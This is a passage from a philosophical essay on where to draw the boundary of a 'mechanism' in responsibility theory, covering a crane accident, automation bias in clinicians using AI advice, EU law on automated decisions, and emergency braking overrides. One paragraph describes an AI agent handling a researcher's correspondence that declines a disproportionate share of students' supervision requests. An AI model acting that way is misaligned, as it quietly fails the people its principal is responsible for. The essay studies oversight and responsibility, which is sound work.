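We don't have to resolve that inconsistency to judge the supervisor. An investigator could take away his tablet and see whether any lift goes differently. She should repeat the experiment with the operator distracted, because a supervisor who could stop the crane but seldom needed to might make no difference while the operator was paying attention. If taking away the tablet changes nothing in either case, he had no control over the lifts, even if the rules gave him authority over them.

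## Fourth view: no single boundary exists

The crane accident has several correct explanations, each involving different parts of the system. Perhaps, then, there is no single boundary for a theory of responsibility to identify. One response is to test the person, or the causes of the person's action, instead of a mechanism. Another is to keep mechanisms but assign a separate one to each person involved in an accident. A third is to let the mechanism's boundary depend on what an investigator wants to know. These proposals can lead to different conclusions about who was in control.

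### Testing the agent

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most natural version of the theory concerns how agents respond to reasons and doesn't mention mechanisms. In its example, Frank Zappa plays the banjo freely only if he would have stopped in at least some cases where he had a reason to. For instance, he would have put the banjo down if Jimi Hendrix had asked him to play the guitar. In a Frankfurt version of the case, a demon called Jerry Garcia stands ready to make Zappa keep playing. Zappa still seems to play freely, but he would have kept playing no matter what Hendrix asked.

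Cases like this led Fischer to test mechanisms instead of agents. In "Reasons-Responsiveness, Agents, and Mechanisms" (2013), McKenna argues for going back to agents. Any process that leads to an action contains smaller processes. If we hold only one of these fixed, it may respond to too few reasons to make anyone responsible. If we add enough of them to cover a suitable range of reasons, the result does whatever the agent does, so we might as well test the agent.

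McKenna accepts Frankfurt's verdict, so he needs Zappa himself to be responsive to reasons while Garcia is watching. One way to defend this is to compare Zappa to a glass packed in foam. The glass wouldn't break if dropped, but it is still fragile, because the foam hasn't changed the glass itself. Garcia hasn't changed Zappa either. The philosopher Michael Fara treats interveners this way, although he concludes that agents like Zappa are able to do otherwise, which Frankfurt denies.

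This defence works only if we know that the intervener isn't part of the agent, which is obvious for a demon but not always for an organisation. Suppose the safety team at the crane's maker would withdraw the camera software if it received enough near-miss reports, but the sales director would overrule the team. Too few reports arrive, so he never has to. If we set him aside, as we set Garcia aside, the company was responsive when it kept the software on sale. But he works for the company, and a company that would overrule its own safety team doesn't seem very responsive. To decide whether to set him aside, we need to know what belongs to the agent, and that question is much like the question of what belongs to the mechanism.

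### Testing the causes

In *Causation and Free Will* (2016), Carolina Sartorio argues that an action's freedom depends only on its actual causes and whatever underlies them. *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* (2022) describes her example of two gunmen who each shoot an enemy out of revenge. One would have held his fire if he had learned that his victim had five children to support, while the other would have fired anyway. Fischer would say that only the first acted freely. But the two shootings could have had very similar causes, so it is hard to see how the difference in freedom could lie in what actually happened.

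Sartorio's solution is to count absences of reasons as causes. The first gunman fired partly because there were no children to consider, whereas their absence didn't influence the second. Similarly, Zappa plays the banjo partly because Hendrix hasn't asked for the guitar. We don't have to hold a mechanism fixed to establish this, because the absence is already part of the actual sequence.

One objection is that this allows too many causes. If someone stays at home partly because no interesting films are showing, he also stays at home partly because no intruders are driving him out. The 2022 paper finds no good way to separate relevant absences from irrelevant ones. It suggests keeping Fischer's imagined cases and adopting David Lewis's view that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history. Knowing that the first gunman would have spared a father gives us information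 about the process that led him to shoot.

Garcia also creates a difficulty for Sartorio. If Hendrix had asked for the guitar, Zappa would have played the banjo anyway, so it isn't clear that Hendrix's not asking made any difference. Sartorio describes a witness to a robbery who decides not to phone the police, unaware that an accomplice would have cut the line. She denies that his omission caused the outcome, since he couldn't have prevented it. She thinks absences of reasons can be causes in similar circumstances, although omissions can't. But Hendrix's not asking is both an omission and an absence of a reason, so she needs to explain why it counts as a cause.

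### A crane with nobody in the cab

Suppose the builder removes the operator and lets the software lower loads on a timetable. The camera misses a man in the drop zone, and a load that no single agent lowered hits him.

An agent-based theorist would look for people who acted earlier, such as the manager who removed the operator and the engineer who released the software. She could also test the builder or the maker as a group agent, in List and Pettit's sense. But the two companies together aren't a group agent, so she would have no agent to test that corresponds to the whole system, which gives her a reason to reject the widest boundary. This doesn't help her with smaller boundaries if, as Clark and Chalmers think, an agent can include a notebook.

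Sartorio can trace the causes through any number of people and machines without saying where a mechanism ends. The load came down partly because the software registered nobody. But a heater also stays off because a room isn't cold, and nobody thinks the heater acts freely. Her theory is about the freedom of agents, so she too would have to examine what the manager and the engineer did. Perhaps the manager removed the operator partly because he had received no reports of near misses. His decision may have been sensitive to how safe the crane was if there had been no near misses, but it was sensitive only to the reports if dozens had gone unreported.

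Whether that matters depends on what a reason is, and Sartorio tries to stay neutral about this. If reasons are facts, such as a man's being in the yard, the camera and the reporting system affect whether people's actions are sensitive to those facts. If reasons are beliefs and desires, we can examine the manager's sensitivity without looking beyond his mind. Sartorio doesn't have to individuate mechanisms, but she faces a similar choice between narrow and wide boundaries when she has to say what reasons are.

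### A mechanism for each person

Another option is to keep mechanisms but stop looking for a single one behind each accident. Veluwenkamp defines meaningful human control relative to an agent and a context. A system is under a person's meaningful control if, in that context, she has the kind of control over it that makes her morally responsible. So the same system can be under one person's control and not another's. His definition doesn't mention mechanisms, but we can extend the idea to the original crane accident, in which the operator was in the cab.

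| Person | Action | A reason to do otherwise | What may have produced the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Lowers the load | A man is in the drop zone | Her judgement and the screen |
| Engineer | Releases the software | The camera fails in fog | Her judgement and the test results |
| Site manager | Cuts the operators' training | Operators overestimate the camera | His judgement and the maker's brochure |

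This view allows a person's mechanism to include equipment, which the narrow view does not, but it never combines several people into one mechanism, as the wide view does. The operator may have lacked control over the lift because her screen was unreliable, while the engineer had full control over releasing the software behind it. These verdicts are consistent because they concern different actions.

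This view also makes the ownership condition easier to satisfy, because nobody has to take responsibility for a mechanism that includes strangers. And the engineer can't excuse her own actions by pointing out that the operator accepted blame.

But the table lists only what *may* have produced each action. We still have to decide whether the screen is part of the operator's mechanism, so the individuation objection now arises separately for each person.

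There may also be accidents that nobody controlled. Suppose the engineer warns customers about fog, the manager reads the warning and tells the operators to be careful, and the operator is as careful as anyone could be with that screen. Each responds sensibly to reasons, but none of them notices that the site has no way to detect people in fog. A defender of the wide view could call this a failure of the whole system. That failure doesn't imply that one of the three controlled the outcome, and a theory that assesses people separately at least avoids that mistaken inference.

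### Whose reasons count

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven face a similar choice, because their tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant people's reasons but doesn't specify who those people are. Veluwenkamp argues that the system should track normative reasons, the facts that count in favour of an action, rather than whatever motivates someone. On some moral theories, however, normative reasons are the same for everybody. The man in the drop zone gives anyone a reason to stop the load. If the crane responds to him, we can't tell whether it is responding to the operator's reasons, the engineer's or a passer-by's. Tracking therefore can't establish who is responsible unless some reasons belong to particular people.

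Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, reply that people have reasons because of their roles. Their example is the head of a research group who lets an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks without asking permission at each step, handle her correspondence. Each time the agent declines a meeting, there is a good reason, such as a slot already being full. But over a week, a disproportionate share of the declined requests comes from students who want supervision. Her role as their supervisor gives her a reason to object to this pattern, even though no single refusal was a mistake.

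Choosing her as the relevant person also means we have to examine the instructions she gave before the agent started, a whole week of its decisions, and her review of them afterwards. If we had started from one student's complaint about one meeting, we might have looked only at a full calendar.

Baum and colleagues accept that their answer limits the theory to cases where somebody has such a role. On a building site, several people usually do. The operator, the engineer and the manager all have duties concerning the drop zone, and each set of duties would lead us to examine a different process. Roles therefore fit well with the proposal to give each person a separate mechanism, but they don't provide a boundary for the whole accident.

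### A boundary for each purpose

If each phenomenon has its own mechanism, the boundary might also depend on why we are asking. In a 2013 paper, "Functions and Mechanisms", Craver argues for a perspectival account, in which the mechanisms we describe depend partly on which of a system's activities interest us. A doctor explaining the noise a heart makes, rather than how it pumps blood, will include the chest wall in the mechanism because it carries the noise to her stethoscope. Her interests help determine what she is explaining, but the chest wall carries sound regardless of them.

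In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) applies tracking and tracing to science, where what is controlled might be an instrument, a method or an entire project. He thinks the boundaries are sharper for a drone or a tank. This is true of the vehicle, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also want to include the reasons of designers and commanders, and it is no easier to draw a line around those people than around a scientific project.

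Safety engineers have a practical method for drawing such lines. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats accidents as failures of control and not simply as chains of broken parts. An analyst begins by identifying a loss and the limits that would prevent it. For the crane, one limit is that no load may come down while anyone is in the drop zone.

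She then draws a hierarchy of controllers, which can be people, programs or organisations. Higher controllers send instructions or rules down, and feedback comes back up. A regulator might set standards for the maker and the builder. The builder trains the operator, who controls the winch. The operator gets feedback from the screen, and the maker gets it from near-miss reports. Each controller also has a model of what it controls, and that model can be wrong. The analyst looks for instructions that were missing, unsafe or badly timed, then asks what feedback would have corrected them. In the crane accident, the operator wrongly believed that the yard was empty. If near-miss reports had not been reaching the maker, it would also have been wrong about how well its camera worked.

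How far up the hierarchy a diagram should go depends on what the analyst can change. An engineer at the manufacturer might leave out the regulator because she has to accept its rules, whereas a government inquiry would probably include it, and both diagrams could be accurate.

But STAMP is a method for preventing accidents, and it uses "control" in a different sense. A program that stops the winch when a load is too heavy is a controller in STAMP, but it can't have guidance control. The regulator may belong in the diagram because a new rule would prevent future accidents, even if nobody there could have known that the old one was inadequate. So a STAMP diagram can show whose decisions are worth examining, but not who was responsible.

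### Choosing the boundary that clears you

If the boundary depends on the purpose of an inquiry, the parties to a dispute can choose purposes that suit them. The maker's lawyers might ask why the operator moved the lever, and draw the boundary around her judgement. Her lawyers might ask why the crane didn't respond to the man, and draw a boundary that includes the camera. Each side could be right about the mechanism it describes and use it to clear its client.

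One reply is to fix the boundary before anything goes wrong. Baum and colleagues propose that a person who delegates work to an AI agent should write down its purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should respect and the conditions under which it must hand control back to a human. The person can revise this document, but others can hold them to it. A dated record would make it harder to redraw the boundary after an accident, but it wouldn't make the original boundary fair. For example, the maker could fix the boundary in advance by stating in the manual that the operator is responsible for checking the drop zone, even though she can't see the yard.

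A court could instead require a verdict to hold under several boundaries. The operator passes the test of reasons-responsiveness if her mechanism is only her judgement, but not if it includes the screen, so the court couldn't conclude that she had control. Suppose the engineer knew about the fog, had accurate test results and could have delayed the release. She passes whether or not the mechanism includes the test results, so the verdict that she controlled the release is more secure. But each added boundary gives a verdict another chance to fail, and a defendant could propose strange ones until it did. Somebody without an interest in the outcome would therefore have to decide which boundaries to consider.

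The best reply seems to be that leaving someone out of one mechanism doesn't clear her of responsibility. The maker may be right that its engineer was not part of the mechanism by which the operator decided to lower the load, but it still has to explain how the engineer decided to release the software. The lawyers' strategy works only if one boundary settles everyone's responsibility, and under the proposal to give each person a separate mechanism, no boundary does.

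People could still choose convenient boundaries for their own mechanisms, but we could limit this by requiring them to apply the same rule to everybody. If the operator's unreliable screen counts as part of how she decided, then an unreliable testing program that the engineer depended on in the same way should count as part of how the engineer decided. The maker could no longer exclude the screen to blame the operator and include the testing program to excuse its own employee. But a rule that excluded both instruments would be just as consistent, so we can't choose between the two rules on consistency alone.

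## Is AI advice an input to the decision or part of what decides?

Suppose a dermatologist examines a mole, a program recommends leaving it alone, and she does. The mole turns out to be a melanoma. On one account, the recommendation was an input to her decision, like a colleague's opinion. She weighed it against what she saw and made her own judgement. On the other, she accepts the program's recommendations so habitually that the program was part of what decided.

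As with the crane's screen, the two accounts differ in what we hold fixed. If the advice was an input, we hold only her judgement fixed and can vary the advice. If the program was part of the mechanism, we also have to hold its blind spots fixed.

We can't describe the wider mechanism as "following the recommendation to leave the mole", since that entails that she leaves it. "Consulting the program and usually accepting its recommendations" avoids this problem, because she could consult it and still disagree.

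### Four possible tests

One test is whether the person deciding forms a view before seeing the AI's advice. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, quotes Orson Xu, the lead author of a study of skin diagnosis. Xu thinks that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI's explanation against it, whereas a non-expert may use the same explanation to form an opinion. But a clinician could also form a view and drop it as soon as the AI gives a different answer, and someone who reads the advice first could still examine it critically.

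We could instead ask whether she can give reasons without mentioning the program, such as the mole's colour or its irregular border. This test is too demanding, because a lot of ordinary testimony would fail it. If the crane operator asks a colleague by radio whether the yard is clear, his answer may be her only reason to think it is, yet we wouldn't usually call him part of how she decides. A more revealing test is whether she would respond to a reason to doubt him, such as a sign that he was looking at the wrong yard. Someone who meets Clark and Chalmers's condition of automatic endorsement might not respond to such a reason.

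The time available for review also matters, since a person with ten seconds to approve a recommendation can't check much. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more as outputs get harder to corroborate. However, the time available shows only what a person could have checked. A doctor with a free hour may still approve a recommendation without looking at the patient's scan.

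The remaining test is how often she departs from bad advice. If she accepts it as readily as good advice, her judgement isn't improving the result. This is the easiest of the four tests to measure, but the obvious ways of counting can mislead.

### A measure of reliance

Researchers often use a judge-advisor framework, in which a "judge" receives advice and decides what to do with it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two measures. The switch fraction is how often people change their initial answer to adopt the advice. The weight of advice is how far they move towards the advice when answers lie on a continuous scale. For example, someone who first estimates a repair at $100, reads a recommendation of $200 and settles on $160 has moved 60% of the way. Neither measure alone distinguishes good advice from bad.

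A better measure for this dispute is *wrong-advice reliance*. Among cases where a person was right at first and the advice was wrong, it is the share in which she gave up her answer.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each. After each answer, the physician saw a language model's answer with the sources it cited, rated whether the sources supported that answer, and could then change the original answer. In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 31 of these cases and abandoned it in 17, so their wrong-advice reliance was 17/48, or 35%.

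Counting every wrong answer that follows wrong advice gives a much higher figure. The study's totals imply that the model was wrong in 92 decisions and the physicians' final answers were wrong in 61 (66%) of those. But in 44 of those 61, the physician had been wrong before seeing the advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of breast imaging, counts a trainee's answer as biased if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. That definition can include mistakes the trainee would have made without the AI.

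When the physicians were wrong and the model was right, they switched to its answer in 110 of 171 cases, or 64%. Their wrong-advice reliance was 35%. If the two rates had been equal, the quality of the advice would have made no difference to whether they switched, so the gap suggests that they were exercising some judgement.

To see how the two rates affect control, suppose that 100 of the dermatologist's patients have melanomas. She would recognise 90 by herself, the program recognises 60, and their mistakes are unrelated. She would therefore recognise 54 of the 60 that the program finds and 36 of the 40 that it misses. Let *a* be the share of right advice she adopts when she was initially wrong, and *r* her wrong-advice reliance. With the program's help, she recognises

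54 + 6*a* + 36(1 − *r*).

| How she uses the advice | *a* | *r* | Melanomas recognised, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0% | 0% | 90 |
| Adopts it only when it is right | 100% | 0% | 96 |
| Has the same rates as the physicians above | 64% | 35% | About 81 |
| Accepts all of it | 100% | 100% | 60 |

The physicians' own accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% because their model was right more often than they were. The dermatologist's program, by contrast, is worse than she is. If its advice is an input, we judge her receptivity by the 90 she could recognise alone, but if the program is part of the mechanism, we judge receptivity by the figure in the last column. As with the crane, we would also need to know whether what she missed followed an understandable pattern.

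### Experiments on wrong advice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists for it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, which helped build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

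According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures for very experienced radiologists were 82.3% and 45.5%. These drops are large, but they don't measure reliance on wrong advice, because we don't know from them which mammograms each radiologist would have rated correctly without a suggestion.

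Later trials used language models. *Trust or Verify* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) is the protocol for a trial designed to measure automation bias in physicians using ChatGPT, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

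Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations included errors. The adjusted difference was 14 points. That figure is an average over all six cases, so if the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the difference in those cases was about 28 points. The average also includes physicians who never looked at the advice, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% consulted ChatGPT.

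In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether it matters if the clinician or the AI gives an analysis first. They assigned 70 clinicians to read a GPT-4 system's analysis either before or after giving their own. Clinicians scored 85% when they read the AI's analysis first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% using only conventional resources. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to detect a difference of ten points and could easily have missed a smaller one. It measured the quality of diagnoses, not how often clinicians followed wrong advice.

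Clinicians who formed a view first then pasted it into the AI, which had instructions to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 29 such cases, all three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's analysis 48% of the time, compared with 3% in a matching sample where the AI went first. The clinician's opinion had apparently become an input to the advice, so agreement between them was weaker evidence than it seemed. Forming a view first is therefore a useful test only if the AI doesn't see that view.

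There is less evidence about officials, and it mostly concerns risk scores rather than language models. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI and judicial decisions, reports a trial in which judges followed an algorithm's recommendations 70% of the time, but also several studies in which people frequently overrode such recommendations. The 70% doesn't show that the judges relied on the algorithm, because they might have made many of the same decisions anyway. Frequent overrides don't necessarily show good judgement either, since in one study of 62 judges, only some did better than the algorithm.

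Evidence from ordinary practice is somewhat more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial that compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with the notes of those who didn't. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes. This is evidence against physicians copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but it doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

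### Whether experience or training helps

Experience often reduced reliance on wrong advice. Very experienced radiologists in the mammography study lost much less accuracy than inexperienced ones, though they still lost a lot. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI findings. When the AI raised false alarms, inexperienced readers called 7 of 30 readings unremarkable, down from 19 of 30 without the AI findings. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable with and without them. The difference is large, but it comes from only a few people.

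The study led by Xu found a similar difference between laypeople and physicians. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that explanations from a language model raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong, while physicians' accuracy stayed steady. However, laypeople judged whether moles were cancerous, while physicians had the harder task of listing possible diagnoses, so expertise may not explain the whole difference.

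We know less about whether training helps. All the physicians in the 2025 ChatGPT trial had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial shows only that the course did not eliminate the problem. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a different remedy on 72 physicians with AI training. Half of them saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, and they scored 7.6 points higher than the others. Three other language models produced the ratings. If habitual acceptance makes a program part of the mechanism, those three models are also part of it when a doctor always follows their ratings.

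### Misled, or no longer judging?

Even with an accurate measure of reliance, we can't always tell which account is right, because people can follow wrong advice for different reasons. Chanda and colleagues found that physicians abandoned a right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one citation supported the model's wrong answer, but in only 2 of 25 when they thought none did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the citations may not have caused the difference.

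Still, these physicians seem to have been weighing the evidence. They had formed a view, read the sources and changed their minds when the sources looked convincing. Their wrong-advice reliance in those cases was 65%, but they resemble people misled by a plausible witness. Someone who approves 65% of wrong recommendations without reading anything has the same score, but the case for counting the program as part of how that person decides is much stronger.

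This weakens the argument that high reliance justifies a wide boundary. We should count the program as part of the mechanism only if the person has also stopped responding to reasons to doubt it. A low reliance score is better evidence for the narrow boundary, because someone who regularly rejects wrong advice must be using something besides the program.

### What European law treats as a decision

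Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives banks a score for how likely a person is to meet payment commitments. In line with the input account, SCHUFA argued that the score was not a decision, because the banks decided independently and any harm came from their decisions.

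The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or end a contract with the person. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the Court's observation that a low score leads to the refusal of a loan "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains that the Court was also worried about a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the score would be a preparatory step and Article 22 would not cover it.

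The ruling resembles the second account, but the Court relied on evidence other than reliance on wrong advice. A bank that investigated every applicant thoroughly might also refuse almost everyone with a low score, because most of them were bad risks. To find out whether the bank was judging for itself, we would have to look at how it treated applicants with misleadingly low scores. The Court was interpreting a law meant to protect people, so it didn't have to settle who had guidance control.

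Article 14 of the EU's AI Act leaves the decision with the human. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias and can disregard or override the output. These duties don't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), and from August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*).

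Awareness may not be enough, since participants in the 2025 ChatGPT trial had studied how to evaluate AI output and the errors still affected them. The power to override also helps little if a person never sees a reason to use it.

### The adviser's responsibility

If the advice was an input, the program's maker is in a similar position to an expert who answers a colleague's question. The maker is responsible for how it built and described the program, and the dermatologist is responsible for accepting the advice.

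Even if the program was part of her mechanism, the maker didn't necessarily decide to leave the mole, because ownership depends on who has taken responsibility for the mechanism, not on who made its parts. But the maker has influenced how she decides as well as what she believes. If the maker concealed the program's error rate, she chose to rely on the program based on bad evidence and arguably never made the mechanism her own. If the maker told her that the program misses 40 melanomas in 100 and she still stopped checking, her claim not to own the mechanism is much weaker.

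So on both accounts, the maker's responsibility depends largely on what it knew, what it disclosed and whether it could foresee that people would stop checking. The choice between the two accounts matters more for the dermatologist. Like the crane operator, she either had control and may be excused by ignorance, or she may have lacked control, and then we would have to look at how she came to rely on the program.

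The SCHUFA ruling makes an adviser's legal position depend on how its clients use its advice. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions* points out that the Court extended Article 22 to companies that supply scores for others to use. The same calculation could therefore count as a decision at one bank and only as information at another. This seems fair to an agency that knows how banks use its scores. It would be unfair to blame an adviser in the same way for a single client's blind trust that it could not have foreseen.

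### Is being part of the mechanism a matter of degree?

Reliance comes in degrees, and the number of melanomas in the table changes smoothly with it. But the same rate of reliance can describe dermatologists who use the program differently, so a wrong-advice reliance of 35% does not make the program 35% part of the mechanism. One dermatologist might consider every recommendation and be persuaded by a third of the bad ones, in which case the advice is always an input. Another might think carefully on most days, when the advice is an input, but approve everything when she is tired, and on those days the program is part of the mechanism.

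It therefore seems better to ask about each decision separately and accept that some cases are borderline. A habit of accepting advice develops over months, and there may be no single day when the program became part of how she decides. Responsibility can still vary by degree. We might blame her less on a day when she had 40 patients than on a quiet one, even if she accepted the advice automatically both times.

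### Findings that would settle a case

An investigator could show the dermatologist pictures of moles like the one she left, along with the program's recommendations, some of them reversed. If her answers depend only on the recommendations, the program is deciding. If they depend only on how the moles look, the program's advice probably made little difference. If they depend on both, the investigator could tell her that the program performs badly on a certain kind of mole and see whether she becomes more careful with that kind. If she does, she is still treating the advice as testimony. The investigator should use recent results, because long use of the program may have weakened her ability to diagnose without it.

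These experiments would show her habits but not what she did with this patient. The investigator also needs records from that day showing, for example, whether she wrote down a diagnosis before the recommendation appeared, how long she looked at the mole, and whether she opened the evidence behind the advice. If she recorded "probably melanoma" and changed it after reading a misleading source, the advice was an input, even if she usually approves every recommendation. If she approved the recommendation within two seconds, without examining the mole, and has ignored every previous warning about the program, we should count the program as part of what decided.

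## Does an automatic override belong to the mechanism when it does not act?

The dermatologist's program gives its advice before she decides, but an automatic override usually acts later, if at all. It monitors how someone operates a machine and takes over the controls when it calculates that an accident is about to happen. Most of the time it does nothing, like Black, who was ready to make Jones shoot Smith but never had to. If Black isn't part of the mechanism behind the shot, perhaps an override that doesn't act isn't part of the mechanism behind a driver's or pilot's action either.

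### Two overrides

Automatic emergency braking in cars uses a camera, radar or both to measure the distance to whatever is ahead and how fast the gap is closing. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time left before a collision. When that time gets too short, the system typically warns the driver, and if she doesn't respond, it applies the brakes.

Suppose a car is travelling at 14 metres per second, about 50 km/h, towards a child in the road, and full braking slows it by 8 metres per second every second. It needs 14²/(2 × 8), or about 12 metres, to stop. A driver who takes a second to react travels another 14 metres first, so she has to notice the child from at least 26 metres away. Between 26 and 12 metres, a driver who has only just noticed the child cannot stop in time, but the automatic system still can. Designers can therefore leave the decision to the driver until she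 can no longer react in time.

The automatic ground-collision avoidance system in the F-16 fighter jet works similarly. It repeatedly calculates the path the plane would take if it rolled upright and climbed, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system performs the manoeuvre, which a conscious pilot can cancel, and then returns control to the pilot. It can save a pilot who has lost consciousness in a tight turn.

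Neither system responds to what anyone is thinking. Black would have stepped in at the first sign that Jones was wavering, whereas emergency braking depends on the road, the car's movement and the driver's use of the controls. *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* (Fischer, 1997) gives a closer parallel, a driving-school car with dual controls. The driver steers to the right, and the instructor would have steered it right if the driver had shown any inclination to go elsewhere. The instructor does nothing, so the driver has guidance control.

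### When the override does nothing

A driver who sees the child and brakes in time has guidance control for the same reason. Her own reasoning led her to brake, and the emergency system never applied the brakes. She deserves credit for stopping even if the car would have stopped without her.

*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) notes that philosophers writing about Frankfurt's examples have rarely used causal models, although these make the causal structure straightforward. A model of the braking case needs only two rules: the car stops if the driver or the system brakes, and the system brakes only if the driver doesn't. Since the driver braked, the system didn't need to.

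An override can also fail to act when it should. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) describes a case in which Hank's car will run over and kill a man unless its software overrides him. The software could do so, but doesn't. This differs from a Frankfurt case, although the device is inactive in both, because Black would have made the death unavoidable, whereas Hank's software would have prevented it. Nothing would have forced Hank to drive on, so we don't need Frankfurt's argument to hold him responsible. The software's failure helps explain why the man died, but not why Hank drove as he did, unless he was counting on the software to intervene.

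Real overrides also sometimes fail, whereas Black is infallible by stipulation. A driver whose braking system sometimes fails to detect pedestrians could still have hit the child, so she has some of the regulative control that Jones lacks.

Another difference is that engineers build safety overrides to bring about what people have good reason to do, so the driver's credit is easier to defend than Jones's blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Susan Wolf thinks that people can deserve blame only if they could have done otherwise, but that praise has no such requirement, because an ability to act irrationally would add nothing to anyone's freedom. Someone who agrees with Wolf could reject Frankfurt's verdict on Jones and still praise the driver.

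The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have discussed a much more powerful safeguard, the *God Machine*, which would make gravely immoral acts impossible. They defend it in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*. They also describe a brain mechanism that would step in whenever someone was about to make a wrong decision. In *Moral Blindness*, their critic John Harris quotes them as accepting that this mechanism would not improve anyone morally, because it would take away the ability to do wrong without improving the person's motives. Harris thinks being good means choosing for a reason not to do wrong, not just happening to do no evil.

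On Fischer's view, a person whose device never has to act can meet Harris's standard. She has lost an alternative, but she still chooses for her own reasons. It makes no difference whether the device was meant to enforce good reasons or bad ones, because it never acted.

### Relying on an override

Jones doesn't know about Black, but a driver usually knows that her car can brake by itself, and she may take more risks as a result, which is called risk compensation. Suppose she meets 100 dangerous situations in a year and brakes in time in 98 of them, which leaves two collisions. A system that prevents four in five of these collisions would reduce the average to 0.4. But if she starts reading messages at the wheel and brakes in time in only 90 situations, the system prevents eight of the ten collisions, leaving two, as many as she had without it.

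In the 90 situations where she brakes in time, the system does nothing, but it has still affected how she drives. *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions* (Swenson, 2016) describes Fischer's distinction between factors that bring an event about and factors that only make it inevitable. Black is the second kind. But if a driver relies on the override, its presence has helped to bring about what she does.

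The driver reads messages because she believes the override is there, whether or not it works. If a mechanic had disconnected it without telling her, she would still have read them. So when we test her mechanism, we should remove the device, as we remove Black, but leave her belief in place. Without that belief she would drive more carefully, and we would no longer be testing the mechanism she actually used.

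With the belief held fixed, she may do badly on the test, because a driver who is looking at her phone will miss most reasons to brake. She is still responsible, because she chose to look at the phone when she was paying attention and knew the danger, and we can trace her responsibility back to that choice, as we do with a drunk driver. If the dealer had told her that the car would stop for every pedestrian, she would have a better excuse, but the excuse would be her false belief rather than a lack of control.

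An override can affect a driver more directly if she treats its inaction as information. Suppose she has learned that the car beeps before anything dangerous happens, and she pulls out to overtake partly because it hasn't beeped. On Sartorio's theory, which counts absences as causes, the missing beep could be one of the causes of her overtaking. The system then informs her in the same way as the crane's screen when it shows "clear", so the arguments about AI advice apply to it. Continuous monitoring matters because it lets the driver treat the absence of a beep as information. Monitoring by itself does not give a device a part in the decision. Black also watched Jones continuously, but he had no part in Jones's decision because Jones learned nothing from being watched.

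### When the override would have blocked the operator

So far the driver has done what she wanted. An override can also stop someone from preventing harm, and then we need to know when people are responsible for what they fail to do.

Fischer and Ravizza originally held that a person can be responsible for an unavoidable action but is responsible for an omission only if she could have done what she omitted. They later changed their minds. Whiteley (1992) sets out the earlier view in *The Requirement of Alternative Possibilities for Moral Responsibility*. In one of their examples, John sees a child drowning, thinks he could easily save it, and walks on because he can't be bothered. Unknown to him, sharks would have eaten him before he reached the child. On the earlier view, he may be responsible for not trying, but not for failing to save the child.

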